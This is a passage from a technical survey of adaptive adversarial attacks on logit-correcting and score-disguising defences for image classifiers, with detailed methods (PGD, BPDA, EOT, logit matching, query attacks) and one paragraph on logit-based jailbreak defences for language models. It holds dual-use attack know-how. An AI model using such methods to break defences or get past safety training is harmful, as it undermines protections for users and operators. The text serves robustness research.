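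The margin loss also helps with very confident classifiers. The cross-entropy gradient contains q − e_y, which shrinks towards zero as the probability of the right class approaches 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once the right class's score leads by about 17, and the largest entry of q − e_y becomes zero. Tramèr and colleagues report cross-entropy gradients of 10⁻⁵ or less for confident predictions, compared with as much as 1 for uncertain ones, whereas margin gradients stay within about a factor of ten. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses such rounding errors as a reason gradient attacks overestimate robustness, and describes a loss that reduces the errors. An attacker can easily avoid the problem here by using the margin loss, or by dividing the corrected scores by a constant before the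 softmax.

### Steps, restarts and targets

Li and colleagues' ten PGD steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the permitted range is 32/255 wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. Ten steps were enough to fool an undefended classifier but may well be too few for an attack that must also evade a corrector. Tramèr and colleagues treat so few steps as a warning sign. They cut one defence's accuracy from 48 to 7 per cent just by taking larger steps, running 250 of them and repeating the attack three times.

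Random restarts matter because an attack can get stuck. Suppose the toy corrector blended the cat and dog scores gradually as the fox score rose, with an equal mix at 2.5. PGD with the margin loss would then move from (6, 5, 2) straight to (5.5, 5.5, 2.5). The corrected cat and dog scores are equal there and the gradient is zero for every pixel, so the attack stops. If the third pixel starts 0.02 brighter, the attack misses this point and soon reaches (5.6, 5.4, 2.6), where the corrected answer is "dog".

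The attacker also has to choose which wrong class to aim for. An untargeted margin loss aims for whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and can waste steps if that class keeps changing. A multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class and succeeds if any run does. That takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet, where an attacker would more sensibly try a handful of classes with high corrected scores. An attacker using logit matching can similarly try several guides.

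Croce and Hein built several of these choices into AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a margin-like loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack can run on a corrected classifier without modification because the corrector, like the original classifier, outputs one score per class. It would be a sensible check, but it would not replace an attack designed for the corrector. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that AutoAttack had only partly broken.

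### When gradients mislead

All of this assumes that following the gradient helps the attacker find adversarial examples. A defence masks its gradients if they don't help, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and measured accuracy is high even though a better search would fool the classifier. One of the thirteen defences unintentionally applied, in effect, log(exp(s)) to each score s. This is mathematically equal to s, but computing it numerically made the gradients unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed this step and switched to a margin loss, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

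Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Gradients shatter when a step of the calculation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. They become random when the defence is random. They vanish or explode when the defence feeds its output back into itself many times. Attackers usually respond to this third case by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the loop. Li and colleagues' corrector has none of these features by design, but a defender could easily add one.

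Suppose the defender rounds the logits to whole numbers before correcting them. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the whole gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far less well, or failed, when they also used the approximation in the forward pass.

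The identity would be a bad approximation of the corrector itself. When the toy attack reached (5.4, 5.6, 2.6), the corrector had swapped two scores, and the attack succeeded only because its gradient accounted for the swap. With the identity in place of g, the attack would have gone on to (5, 6, 3), as if there were no corrector. If a defender used a corrector without derivatives, such as a set of decision trees, the attacker could train a small neural network to imitate it and use that network for the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only when the original step is almost differentiable. Logit matching avoids this problem because it never differentiates the corrector.

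A defender could also make the corrector random, for example by leaving dropout on after training, so that a different half of the hidden units is active each time. The gradient from a single run then reflects one draw, and the next draw may differ. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

∇ₓ E[J(gᵣ(z(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(gᵣᵢ(z(x)), y)

where gᵣ is the corrector with random draw r, and the sum covers n separate draws. The averaging should happen at every step, since combining several finished attacks, each of which followed a poor gradient, helps much less. The loss still has to suit the defence as well. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the noise-based test that *Are Odds Really Odd?* describes. Averaging an ordinary PGD loss over the noise did not defeat it, because the altered images still had unusually high confidence. Averaging the logit-matching loss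 did.

Gradient masking can also weaken a defence that is trained on attacks against itself. If the training attack follows useless gradients, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. A defender who retrains a corrector on end-to-end attacks runs the same risk.

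### Published attacks

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on Li and colleagues' defence. The closest case is in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, which describes an attack on a detector with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The detector's inputs were an image's logits and the average logits of noisy copies of the image. The attack minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for mimicking the target class's average logits and one for making the detector accept the image, and it evaded the detector almost every time. Attacking a corrector is simpler in one respect, because a single output determines the answer and the attacker has no second loss to balance.

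The lack of a published attack is poor evidence that the defence is robust. Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers usually break many at once. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Li and colleagues' recipe comes close to doing this automatically, because it trains a new corrector for whichever attack the defender chooses.

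Recent work has reduced the computation that attacks need and partly automated them. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims to estimate robustness reliably with much less computation. It also repeats the warning that weak attacks, masked gradients and badly chosen settings can make a defence look much more robust than it is. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can write the attacks themselves, and counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their best group of agents broke 87 per cent of defences rewritten as exercises and 37 per cent of those in researchers' original code. Newer models would probably break more.

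The March 2025 version shows where the agents failed across four successive stages. Of the 51 original implementations, the best agent ran 31, made 22 differentiable, checked the gradient with a single step for 13, and extended that to a full attack for 11. Making a defence differentiable is often the hardest part for people too, but Li and colleagues' corrector is already differentiable.

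## What happened when similar defences met adaptive attacks?

Researchers have run adaptive attacks on several defences that resemble Li and colleagues' corrector. Almost none of them protected much better than the base classifier alone. The most similar one compares an image's logits with those of noisy copies of the image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed it in *The Odds are Odd* to detect adversarial examples and to recover their correct class.

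### Using noise to expose an attack

Roth and colleagues suspected that an attack's changes fit one particular picture so closely that random noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. Noise added to an ordinary picture doesn't shift the logits in any particular direction.

Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for x, and let i be any other class. The lead of y over i is

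Lᵢ(x) = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ

The test adds random noise η to the image many times and measures how far the lead falls on average:

Sᵢ(x) = Lᵢ(x) − E[ Lᵢ(x + η) ]

Classifiers confuse some pairs of classes more easily than others, so Roth and colleagues rescale S for each pair, using its mean and standard deviation on training images. They flag an image if S exceeds a threshold for any class i, and choose the thresholds so that about 1 per cent of unaltered images are flagged. The simplest correction rule switches to the class that exceeds its threshold by the most, and keeps the predicted class if no class exceeds its threshold. A more accurate version uses a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the values of S.

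In the three-pixel toy classifier, S would be zero for every picture, because noise averages out when the logits are linear in the pixels. The test works only because the logits of real networks are not linear. Roth and colleagues found that moving in almost any random direction from an adversarial example raises the probability of the true class, a pattern they call an adversarial cone. The rise was usually too small to make that class the most probable, so adding noise and reading off the new label would not have been enough.

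The results were better than those of Li and colleagues. PGD with a budget of 8/255 cut a wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2 to 2.6 per cent. The test flagged 99.1 per cent of the attacked images and 0.2 per cent of the clean ones, and correction raised accuracy under attack to 92.7 per cent. The method also transferred well. On a smaller network, the correction trained on PGD gave the right class for 77.9 per cent of C&W images. Li and colleagues' PGD-trained corrector recovered only 10.3 per cent of C&W images, though on a different dataset.

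Roth and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who knows about it. At each step of PGD, the attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would still give the wrong answer under noise. Detection on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4 per cent and corrected accuracy to 56.0 per cent. Those results seemed respectable for a defence that doesn't require retraining the classifier.

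### Why standard attacks stand out

Tramèr and colleagues explained these figures by looking at the two parts of S separately. S is large if the predicted class starts with an unusually big lead, or if an ordinary lead disappears under noise. PGD does not stop when the label changes, so it builds up an enormous lead. C&W stops just across the border between two classes, where noise easily tips the picture back. Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference:

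| Picture that the classifier labels "dog" | Dog's lead over cat | Average lead with noise | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat after PGD | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Cat after C&W | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Cat after PGD averaged over noise | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Cat after logit matching | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging PGD over noise helps the lead survive but does not limit its size. Logit matching does, because a real picture's lead is ordinary.

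Tramèr and colleagues ran logit matching against Roth and colleagues' own code, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It fooled the classifier every time, and the test flagged only 17 per cent of the images. A more computationally intensive version of the test, with ten kinds of noise, flagged only 10 per cent. Each kind of noise adds another chance of a false alarm, so the defender has to loosen every threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate down. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, which also brings the logits under noise close to the guide's. The test flagged none of the resulting images.

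They measured only detection, but the result for the simple correction rule follows from it. That rule keeps the predicted class whenever no threshold is exceeded. The classifier was wrong on all of the images, and if the test flags none of them, the rule corrects none of them. We don't know whether the logistic regression would have corrected a few, but there is no reason to expect it to do well, since it uses the same values of S.

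The good transfer to C&W was therefore misleading. PGD and C&W both leave traces, though different ones, and neither attack is optimised to remove them.

### A detector that retrains after every attack

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently devised a very similar attack, then changed the defence in response, replacing the statistic S with the small neural detector described earlier. Their base classifier was a ResNet-56 with 92.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the budget was again 8/255. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean images.

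Hosseini and colleagues trained the first detector on an ordinary attack, PGD with the C&W loss. It caught between 99 and 100 per cent of such attacks, depending on the amount of noise, but at most 1.6 per cent of images made by logit mimicry. They then trained a second detector on mimicry and attacked it by adding the detector's loss to the attacker's objective. They trained the third over 25 rounds, each time attacking the current detector and then training it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at the same noise level.

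| Detector's training | Ordinary attack | Logit mimicry | New attack on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 100% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Logit mimicry | not reported | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new attacks | not reported | 83.1% | 2.9% |

A detector that flagged images at random would have caught 5 per cent of the altered ones. These detectors caught a smaller share when the attacks were aimed at them, which means they flagged altered images less often than real photographs.

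The last two columns address different versions of the open question. In the last column, the attacker acts after the defender has finished training, as in the fixed-corrector question, and succeeds easily. In the mimicry column, the attack stays the same while the defender trains on it, as in the retraining question. This training helps the defender considerably. A detector that has seen mimicry misses 37 per cent of it, and the one with 25 rounds of training misses 17 per cent. When false alarms are limited to 1 per cent, however, the two detectors miss 73 and 51 per cent. Some mimicry therefore still evades a retrained detector, and how much depends on how many false alarms the defender will accept.

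Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics "cannot be used to detect adversarial examples", but one experiment cannot support so broad a claim. Their detector had about 12,000 weights, compared with about twenty million in Li and colleagues' corrector. The 1,000 attacked images per round were also little data for a defence meant to cover every possible attack. Each round used only the newest attack, so the detector may have lost the ability to detect older ones, which the attacker could then reuse. The base classifier had ten classes and had not been adversarially trained, and such training would have made its logits harder to control.

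A larger detector with more data would probably have raised the 2.9 per cent somewhat, but there is little sign that it would have defeated the attack. After 25 rounds, the detector had improved by only about one percentage point against a new attack, even though it had become much better at recognising the old one. The experiment is good evidence that alternating attack and retraining does not quickly produce a robust detector, but ruling out every detector would require a proof about the logits themselves.

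### From detection to correction

Any corrector can also serve as a detector if the defender flags each image whose corrected label differs from the base classifier's label. Used this way, Li and colleagues' PGD-trained corrector would have caught at least 75.4 per cent of the PGD images in their test of 1,000 and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the clean ones. So if no detector could find an attack from the logits, no corrector could undo that attack without also spoiling many clean predictions. An attack that no corrector can undo may still be detectable, however, since a detector does not need to identify the right class.

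A corrector is in most respects easier to attack than a detector, because the attacker needs only a wrong final answer, however strange the logits. The detectors of Roth et al. and Hosseini et al. also had information from noisy copies of the input, which a corrector lacks if it sees only a single list of logits.

The larger number of logits on ImageNet may help the defender, but Li and colleagues also allowed changes twice as large. It would still be surprising if their corrector resisted an attack that defeated these detectors so completely.

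### Training the logits to stay still

If an attack could hardly move the logits, a corrector would have little to repair. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to achieve this by changing how the base classifier learns. During adversarial training they added a penalty

λ · D( z(x), z(x′) )

where x′ is an attacked version of x, D measures how far apart the two lists of logits are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They reported 27.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against white-box targeted attacks at 16/255, compared with 3.9 per cent for adversarial training without the penalty. That was the best result on ImageNet at the time.

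In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for longer on the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent and produced its chosen wrong class 98.6 per cent of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

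Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. PGD then needed more steps to maximise the loss, but it still succeeded. They also noted that logit pairing trains partly on clean images and uses targeted attacks, so it does not minimise the worst-case loss as Mądry and colleagues' formulation does.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested more versions of the method on more datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two variants that need little computation and no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of random pairs of images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with logit squeezing had 70.6 per cent accuracy under PGD with its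 usual settings. PGD with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random restarts reduced that to 5.0 per cent.

The full method did better in some settings. On CIFAR-10, with a large budget of 16/255, it kept 10.7 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3 per cent for a network that had adversarial training on half of its images. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether this small gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface.

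Kannan and colleagues' longest attacks on ImageNet took ten steps of up to 2/255, the same settings that Li and colleagues used a year later.

### Spreading each class over many outputs

An attacker can change an ordinary classifier's answer by raising a single logit far enough. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed a remedy from telecommunications. They give each class a codeword, which is a list of plus and minus ones, and train the network to output the codeword of the class in the picture. The probability of class k is then proportional to

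max( tanh(z) · Cₖ, 0 )

where Cₖ is the codeword and tanh squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1. The predicted class is the one whose codeword agrees best with the outputs.

This last step is a kind of corrector with fixed rules. In their 32-entry code, any two codewords differ in 16 places, so if the outputs are all close to 1 or −1, seven of them can have the wrong sign without changing the answer. If each output independently had the wrong sign one time in ten, the decoder would almost never fail. But attacks are not random, as Verma and Swami acknowledge. An attacker can choose which outputs to flip, and may be able to flip many with the same change to the image. Verma and Swami split the outputs among several separate networks to make this harder.

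They reported 57.4 per cent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with the 32-entry code, ten points more than an adversarially trained network. As described earlier, the defence's unstable logarithms made its gradients misleading. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and used a margin loss, accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five restarts for each, reduced it to below 5 per cent.

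In the original results, accuracy was still nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. No ten-class classifier can score better than about 10 per cent on identical grey squares, so the attack must have been missing adversarial examples. Verma and Swami had read the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy eventually fell towards zero.

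Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, used an attack much like logit matching. It picks the codeword of a wrong class and repeatedly pushes whichever output is furthest from its target towards that target, ignoring the decoder. On CIFAR-10 it produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6 per cent of images, with a typical change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the success rate does not translate into robust accuracy at 8/255.

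The number of iterations mattered here too. A search with 100 iterations succeeded on only 69.3 per cent of the images, and the best result took 2,000. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports that these codes resist adaptive attacks better when the networks are independent and the codewords differ in many places. This fits the original reasoning, because redundancy helps only if the outputs do not fail together.

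### Repairing each input as it arrives

Many newer defences do extra work on every input, such as cleaning up the image before classifying it or adjusting values inside the network. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for all but the first defence in the table, where it was 2/255.

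| What the defence does to each input | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy in re-evaluation | Base classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects values inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image until altered copies of it get matching outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the image with a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
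| Changes the image until a trained detector accepts it | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Attacks the image again, away from all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The last column matters most. Several of these defences still look fairly strong after re-evaluation, but only because their designers had added them to adversarially trained classifiers. Four of the nine made such a classifier less robust. A corrector on an ordinary ResNet-50 can't benefit from the underlying network in this way, because that network's own accuracy under PGD is zero.

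The defence in the first row is the most like logit correction. It assumes that an attack distorts the values inside a network more with each layer, and it adds corrections to restore them. Its designers tested it as Li and colleagues tested theirs, by attacking the base classifier and passing the finished images to the defence. They reported about 50 per cent accuracy, and Croce and colleagues got 34.5 per cent when they repeated the test. An attack can succeed while the defence is making corrections, as long as the final answer is wrong. It therefore does not have to steer the corrections towards zero, which was the designers' reason for calling an adaptive attack infeasible. With an approximate gradient through the defence, the same 20 steps of PGD cut accuracy to 9.5 per cent, and a stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6 per cent.

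The defence in the last row can raise a classifier's score without changing its answers. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, move each image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. This flattens the loss and confuses attacks that depend on it, but hardly ever changes the predicted class. An adversarial example for the base classifier therefore works on the defended one too. Using an attack that sees only the predicted labels, Croce and colleagues got 66.6 per cent both with and without the defence. Alfarra and colleagues had noted that an attacker could exploit the base classifier in this way, but argued that attackers with limited access are more realistic and that defences that stop them should count as useful.

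Some of the inflated scores arose because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the classifier already misclassifies the original. Researchers who ran it on a robust base classifier and passed the results to their defence were therefore testing mostly on clean images. The defence with the differential equation scored 60.9 per cent accuracy this way, but 52.2 per cent when it was given the altered images whether or not they had fooled the base classifier.

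The main exception to the general failure is the generative model, which raised accuracy from zero to 33.7 per cent. Croce and colleagues found no attack that removed the gain entirely. However, this accuracy is still lower than adversarial training achieves, and the generative model took 176 times as much computation as the base classifier. It also had access to the whole image, so it could use information that the logits no longer contain.

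In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) avoid both the extra computation and the awkward gradients. They identify which directions among the features that feed into the logits are hardest for an attacker to exploit, and discard the rest. This changes only the weights in the network's last layer, so standard attacks can be run on it without approximation. They report consistent gains under adaptive attacks, including on classifiers that were already robust. Their method cannot be applied to logits alone, because it changes how the network computes them.

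The two CLIP defences discussed earlier also repair each input as it arrives, and label leaking inflated their scores.

### Language models

Language models also compute logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Some defences adjust these logits as the model generates text, for example by favouring the tokens that a more cautious model would produce, to make refusals of harmful requests more likely. In general, such defences have reduced the success of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, but have worked less well against attackers who could adapt their prompts to the defence. These results are only loosely comparable with those for image classifiers, because an attacker can usually write any prompt, with no perturbation budget, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, so an early mistake can affect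 the rest of the answer.

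## Does it help if the attacker sees only the output scores?

Most of the attacks described so far use the base classifier's weights. A company that runs an image classifier as an online service can keep those weights and the corrector secret and return only the final scores or only the predicted label. Attacks then take more time and resources, but this secrecy doesn't remove any adversarial examples, because the label an altered image gets does not depend on what the attacker knows.

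### Attacking through queries

In a score-based attack, the attacker sends slightly different versions of an image to the service and compares the scores it returns. The attacker usually tries to lower L(x), the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. L(x) is the margin loss with its sign reversed.

Some of these attacks estimate a gradient. They pick a random direction u, move the image a small distance μ along it, and compute

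(L(x + μu) − L(x)) / μ · u

Averaged over enough directions, this estimate points roughly the same way as the true gradient. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) used 30 random directions per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet for two attacks of this type. Other attacks skip the estimate and search at random. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the lead falls. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.78 to 39.38 per cent after 100 queries per image, and to 0.09 per cent after 2,500.

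A query attack on a corrected classifier attacks both networks, even if the attacker doesn't know the corrector exists, because the scores come from the corrector. Suppose the attacker in the toy example tries brightening each pixel of the cat picture by 0.1. Brightening the first pixel raises cat's lead from 1 to 2, and brightening the second cuts it to 0. Brightening the third raises the fox score to 3, so the corrector mistakenly swaps the cat and dog scores and the service returns "dog".

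If the service returns only labels, the attacker can use a decision-based attack. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as a photograph of a dog, and moves it towards the cat picture while keeping the label wrong. A binary search finds the border between the classes, and further queries show which way to move along it to get closer to the cat picture. This typically takes thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues ran one such attack on the undefended network for 2,500 queries. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, accuracy was still 94.1 per cent, whereas Square Attack had reduced it to 0.3 per cent. At a budget of 2.5, the label-only attack cut accuracy to 10.4 per cent.

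In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to craft images that may fool the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe a version that adapts to the defence. The attacker sends training images to the service and trains the substitute on the labels it returns. They then alter the images slightly in directions to which the substitute is sensitive, ask the service to label the new images too, and train the substitute again. Finally, they run a standard gradient attack on the substitute and submit the resulting images to the service, hoping that these will fool it too. An untargeted MIM attack of this kind left an undefended network with 79.3 per cent accuracy when the attacker had 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, and 25.9 per cent when the attacker had all of them.

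Li and colleagues' defence may be unusually vulnerable to transfer attacks, because its base classifiers are standard networks that anyone can download. An attacker who guesses which one the service uses can download an exact copy and run logit matching on it without querying the service.

### Disguising the scores

Li and colleagues alter the logits to correct a wrong label. Other defences alter the logits to mislead attackers who rely on the scores, and deliberately keep the label the same.

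If a defence leaves every image's label unchanged, the defended and undefended classifiers have the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy. Decision-based attacks and adversarial images transferred from a substitute model work as well as before. The defence can only hinder attacks that use the scores to search for adversarial examples.

Chen and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), was the first of this kind. It divides the possible values of the lead into intervals of width τ = 6 and reverses the direction of change within each one. In the lowest interval, the linear version of AAA turns a true lead L into roughly 6 − L. As an attacker brings the true lead down from 5 to 1, the visible lead rises from 1 to 5, so the attacker concludes that the changes are hurting the attack and discards them. AAA adjusts the logits over 100 small optimisation steps,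 which also bring the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

With AAA, the same CIFAR-10 network had 80.59 per cent accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries, while an adversarially trained network had 67.44 per cent. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under the attack was 62.51 per cent with AAA and 9.25 per cent without it. But AAA hardly ever changes a label, so the images that reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.09 per cent would also fool the defended one. The defended network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most about 0.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness and aim only to stop score-based attacks.

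An attacker who suspects the trick can search in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy with the linear version fell from 81.36 to 57.31 per cent. They therefore proposed a second version, based on a sine curve, in which the visible lead sometimes moves with the true lead and sometimes against it. With that version accuracy stayed at 76.41 per cent, but 100 queries are few for an attack that must first work out which direction to search.

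Later attacks with larger budgets did much better. With the default settings, the sine curve has a dip where the true lead is about 4.3 and a peak where it is about 1.7. An ordinary attack gets stuck in the dip. An attacker who then raises the visible lead will reach the peak, and lowering it again from there will bring the true lead towards zero. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, and Dashtbani and colleagues describe attacks that change direction whenever they stop making progress. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), changing direction raised the share of successful attacks on the sine version from 45.8 to 81.4 per cent. The successful attacks needed about 2,900 queries on average, compared with 115.

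### A curve with two branches

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to withstand such reversals. It also uses intervals of width τ, but cuts each one into narrow strips that alternate between two lines. On the upper line, the visible lead falls when the true lead falls. On the lower line, it rises. If b is the start of the interval and r = L − b, the two lines are

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h) · r

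lower: b + hτ − h · r

where h is a constant between 0 and 1. With the settings in their experiments, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, neighbouring values of the true lead can look completely different:

| True lead | Visible lead, linear AAA | Visible lead, DLD |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.53 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 1.53 |

An attacker who reduces the true lead from 4.1 to 4.0 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. Every smaller true lead in the interval then looks worse, so the attack stalls unless a single step takes the true lead below zero.

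Fu and colleagues tested DLD on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05. They modified Square Attack in three ways. One version reverses direction when stuck, one accepts worse images with a fixed probability, and one does so less and less often as the attack goes on, a method known as simulated annealing. These are the accuracies for a wide ResNet-50:

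| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Fixed chance of accepting worse images | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD clearly resists reversal. Its lowest accuracy, 60.9 per cent, comes under an attack that leaves an undefended network with 58.1 per cent, so this result is weak evidence of how DLD would fare against a strong adaptive attack. Fu and colleagues describe DLD as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender, but that holds only for the few attacks and defences in their table.

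They also prove a bound for a version that picks the upper line at random with probability p. If every step changes the true lead by less than s, and the lead starts at τ or more, an attack that accepts only visible improvements succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, however many queries it makes. For τ = 6, s = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is about 1 in 2,000. In practice the standard attack beat the random version on about 30 per cent of the images, so real steps must often be larger than in this example, or the starting leads smaller.

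The formulas also suggest a much simpler attack, which none of the four versions uses. The two lines produce the same visible lead only at the start of an interval. In the lowest interval, any visible lead below 1.8 comes from the lower line and any above it from the upper line. A visible lead of 0.60 therefore means a true lead of (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0, and 4.53 means (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true lead after every query and run the standard attack on those values. That should reduce accuracy to about 1.6 per cent, the figure without the defence, and it works for the random version too.

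### Random scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by a positive factor drawn at random for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the lead the attacker sees varies from query to query. A true lead of 1 appears as 2 if the factor is 2, while a smaller true lead of 0.5 appears as 50 if the factor is 100.

In this test, the attacker knows the defence but not the factors, and can make 10,000 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.05. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 43.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 and 48.5 per cent of ImageNet images for a ResNet-50. Without the defence, it succeeded on all of them. An adaptive attack sends each image several times and averages the results, as in EOT. Its success rate on the ResNet-18 was 36 per cent when it sent each image once, 43 per cent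 when it sent each image ten times and 73 per cent when it sent each image 100 times.

Dividing one gap between logits by another immediately removes any factor that multiplies every logit equally, whereas averaging is slow. For logits (6, 5, 2), the lead divided by the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1/4, and it stays 1/4 if the defence doubles or halves all the logits. The ratio has the same sign as the true lead, so an attacker could try to lower the ratio instead. Croce and Hein used a ratio of this kind for the margin-like loss in AutoAttack, for much the same reason. Dashtbani and colleagues tried only averaging. A ratio attack would be harder if the service returned probabilities, because a large factor makes most of them round to zero, but the attacker could repeat a query until a small factor came up.

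### The noise-based test and a substitute model

Roth and colleagues' noise-based logit test failed completely against attackers with full access. Mahmood and colleagues tested it against an attacker who had to use a substitute model, and found that its benefit depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had all the training data, the test raised accuracy under the untargeted MIM attack from 25.9 to 57.8 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy only from 11.1 to 13.5 per cent.

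Detection may help by depriving the attacker of data, because Mahmood and colleagues' attacker discards any image that the service rejects. But the gain on CIFAR-10 came with a fall of 21 percentage points in accuracy on clean images, to about 71 per cent. Every rejected adversarial image also counts as a success for the defence, so a detector that rejects many clean images will get some of its gain by chance.

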